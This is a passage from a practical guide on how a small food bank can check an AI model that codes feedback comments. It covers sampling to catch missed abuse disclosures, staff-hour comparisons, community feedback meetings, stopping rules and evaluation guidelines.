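No affordable sample can show that a model has caught every disclosure of abuse. Suppose the food bank's model flags 100 comments for safety, and staff read 300 of the other 1,100 without finding a disclosure. If 1 percent of the unflagged comments were disclosures, a sample of 300 would contain none about 5 percent of the time. The model may therefore have missed up to about 1 percent, or 11 comments. An exact calculation lowers this to 9 because staff have read more than a quarter of the unflagged comments. To be 95 percent sure that no disclosures remained, they would have to read 1,045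 of the 1,100.

Organisations with little money might as well read every comment. At 30 seconds each, 1,200 comments a year take 10 hours. Staff should read them as they arrive, because a report of danger made in March is little use if nobody reads it until December. That means about 23 comments a week, or 12 minutes. Even 5,000 comments a year would take about 48 minutes a week. A tired reader can miss a disclosure too, but at least a person will have read every comment.

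Reviewers who read only the comments that the model has placed under sensitive themes, as Marston and colleagues propose for needs, would miss the disclosures it has placed elsewhere. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *An introduction to human in the loop* (2026) argues more generally that an algorithm that misclassifies a protection risk does real harm, and that human review should catch the error before it reaches people.

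An organisation with 50,000 comments a year would need about eight hours a week for this reading. If it cannot spare the time, it needs a separate reporting route, such as a phone number that a trained person answers, and should advertise that route wherever it asks for comments. Some people will still disclose abuse in the comment box, so staff should also read everything the model flags at its most cautious setting.

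### Staff hours

The table compares three ways for the food bank to answer its question. Coding takes two minutes a comment, reading for signs of danger takes 30 seconds and removing names takes another 15 seconds. The first column is the sample from step 2, and the third includes the extra 100 Arabic comments from step 7.

| Task | Hand-code 400 | Hand-code all 1,200 | Model with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
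| Decision, codebook and pilot | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Coding by hand | 13 | 40 | 14 |
| Reading for danger, removing names | 7 | 0 | 15 |
| Setting up and running the model | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Calculations and write-up | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total staff hours | 33 | 53 | 49 |

At this scale, using the model takes four hours less than coding everything by hand and 16 hours more than coding a sample by hand. It narrows the margin on the gap from the sample's 5 points to 3. The case for a model is stronger with 5,000 comments, because coding them all by hand would take about 180 hours and using the model just under 100. Nearly two-thirds of that shorter time would go on reading the comments for signs of danger and removing names.

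These are planning figures, which staff should replace with their own timings from the pilot. The one measured rate comes from KoboToolbox's two experts, who each took an average of 7.5 hours to code 150 transcripts, or three minutes per transcript. Most of those answers were 50 to 125 words long, and many comments are shorter.

Marston and colleagues claim a 94 percent time saving by comparing those 7.5 hours with 25 minutes of clicking in KoboToolbox's software. They left out the time spent verifying the codes, on the grounds that human coding needs verifying too. If a reviewer spent 20 seconds on each transcript, about as long as the reviewers of the disability benefits consultation did, the saving would be 83 percent. At a minute each, it would be 61 percent. The 61 percent figure is in line with the UK government's *AI consultation analysis tool CAT evaluation*, in which the Department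 for Transport estimates a saving of 50 to 70 percent of the whole cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation.

### Taking the results back to the speakers

All the checks so far compare the model's coding with that of staff, but only the people who made the comments can say whether staff understood them. Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* points out that AI in survey tools influences what is kept, grouped and made visible. CDAC Network wants communities affected by crises to have a meaningful say in how AI works in humanitarian response.

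The food bank could hold one meeting in each language to present the main themes, the corrected shares and the decision it is considering. It would ask families whether a theme is missing, whether any label misdescribes the problem, and whether delivery would solve it. Families might explain that neighbours collect their parcels because the queue is humiliating, not because the site is far away. Delivery would then help, but so would an appointment system. The two meetings would take about 10 staff hours, including preparation.

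Staff should also phone some of the people whose comments the two coders could not agree on, if those people left a number and agreed to be contacted. Ten short calls would settle some cases that more recoding could not.

These conversations cannot replace the random sample, because non-response and courtesy bias affect them too. Staff should paraphrase comments instead of reading them out, because neighbours may recognise the speaker. Staff should also leave out anything about abuse or named staff.

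### When to stop

The food bank agrees on these rules before it starts:

- If a hand-coded sample answers the question and nobody needs a code on every comment, don't use a model.
- If alpha between the two coders is still below 0.67 after two revisions of the codebook, merge the code with another or drop it.
- If no model meets the target after three prompts, code by hand.
- If the corrected margin is no narrower than the margin from the human codes alone, report the human figures for that code.
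- If the range still includes the decision line when the hours run out, tell the board that the comments do not settle the question. It can then decide on cost, or on visits to the estate.

Deciding not to use a model is a normal result of checking it. Code for America tells its researchers that they can reject an AI tool that does not produce what the task needs.

### Evidence, judgement and published guidance

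Some parts of this procedure have much better support than others.

| Part | Basis |
|---|---|
| Random blind sample and correction | Mathematical proof, and tests on real data |
| Separate error rates for each group | Mathematical proof, and real interviews coded by 2023 models |
| Clearer codebook before coding | Experiment on one coding task |
| Reading every comment for danger | Sampling arithmetic |
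| Pilot of 50, agreement targets, stopping rules | Convention and judgement |
| Returning results to speakers | Ethical principle and judgement |

Evaluation bodies agree with the general approach. In November 2025 the UK Evaluation Society published voluntary guidelines with four principles: transparency and competence, human control, risk management, and quality assurance. BetterEvaluation's *AI in Evaluation* describes the guidelines as adaptable for charities. gLOCAL Evaluation Week's *The UKES AI Principles in Practice* announces a training session that applies them to three cases, including coding interviews with survivors of domestic violence. The United Nations Evaluation Group's reference document (UNEG, 2025) sets out five ethical principles and argues for a more comprehensive protocol. *SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) gives aid agencies tools and examples meant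 to keep checks proportionate.

There is less evidence for particular methods. The Innovation and Research Caucus's *Using AI in Evaluation*, a British review that included interviews with evaluators, found that practice is moving faster than published evidence in some areas, particularly qualitative synthesis.

A small charity can't build custom software or run a review board for AI, as IEG does, but it can follow IEG's rule on disclosure. IEG reports which model it used, how it validated the results and how accurate they were. The food bank can do the same on half a page, including the error rates for each language, the corrected figures with their ranges, and the number of prompts it tried.
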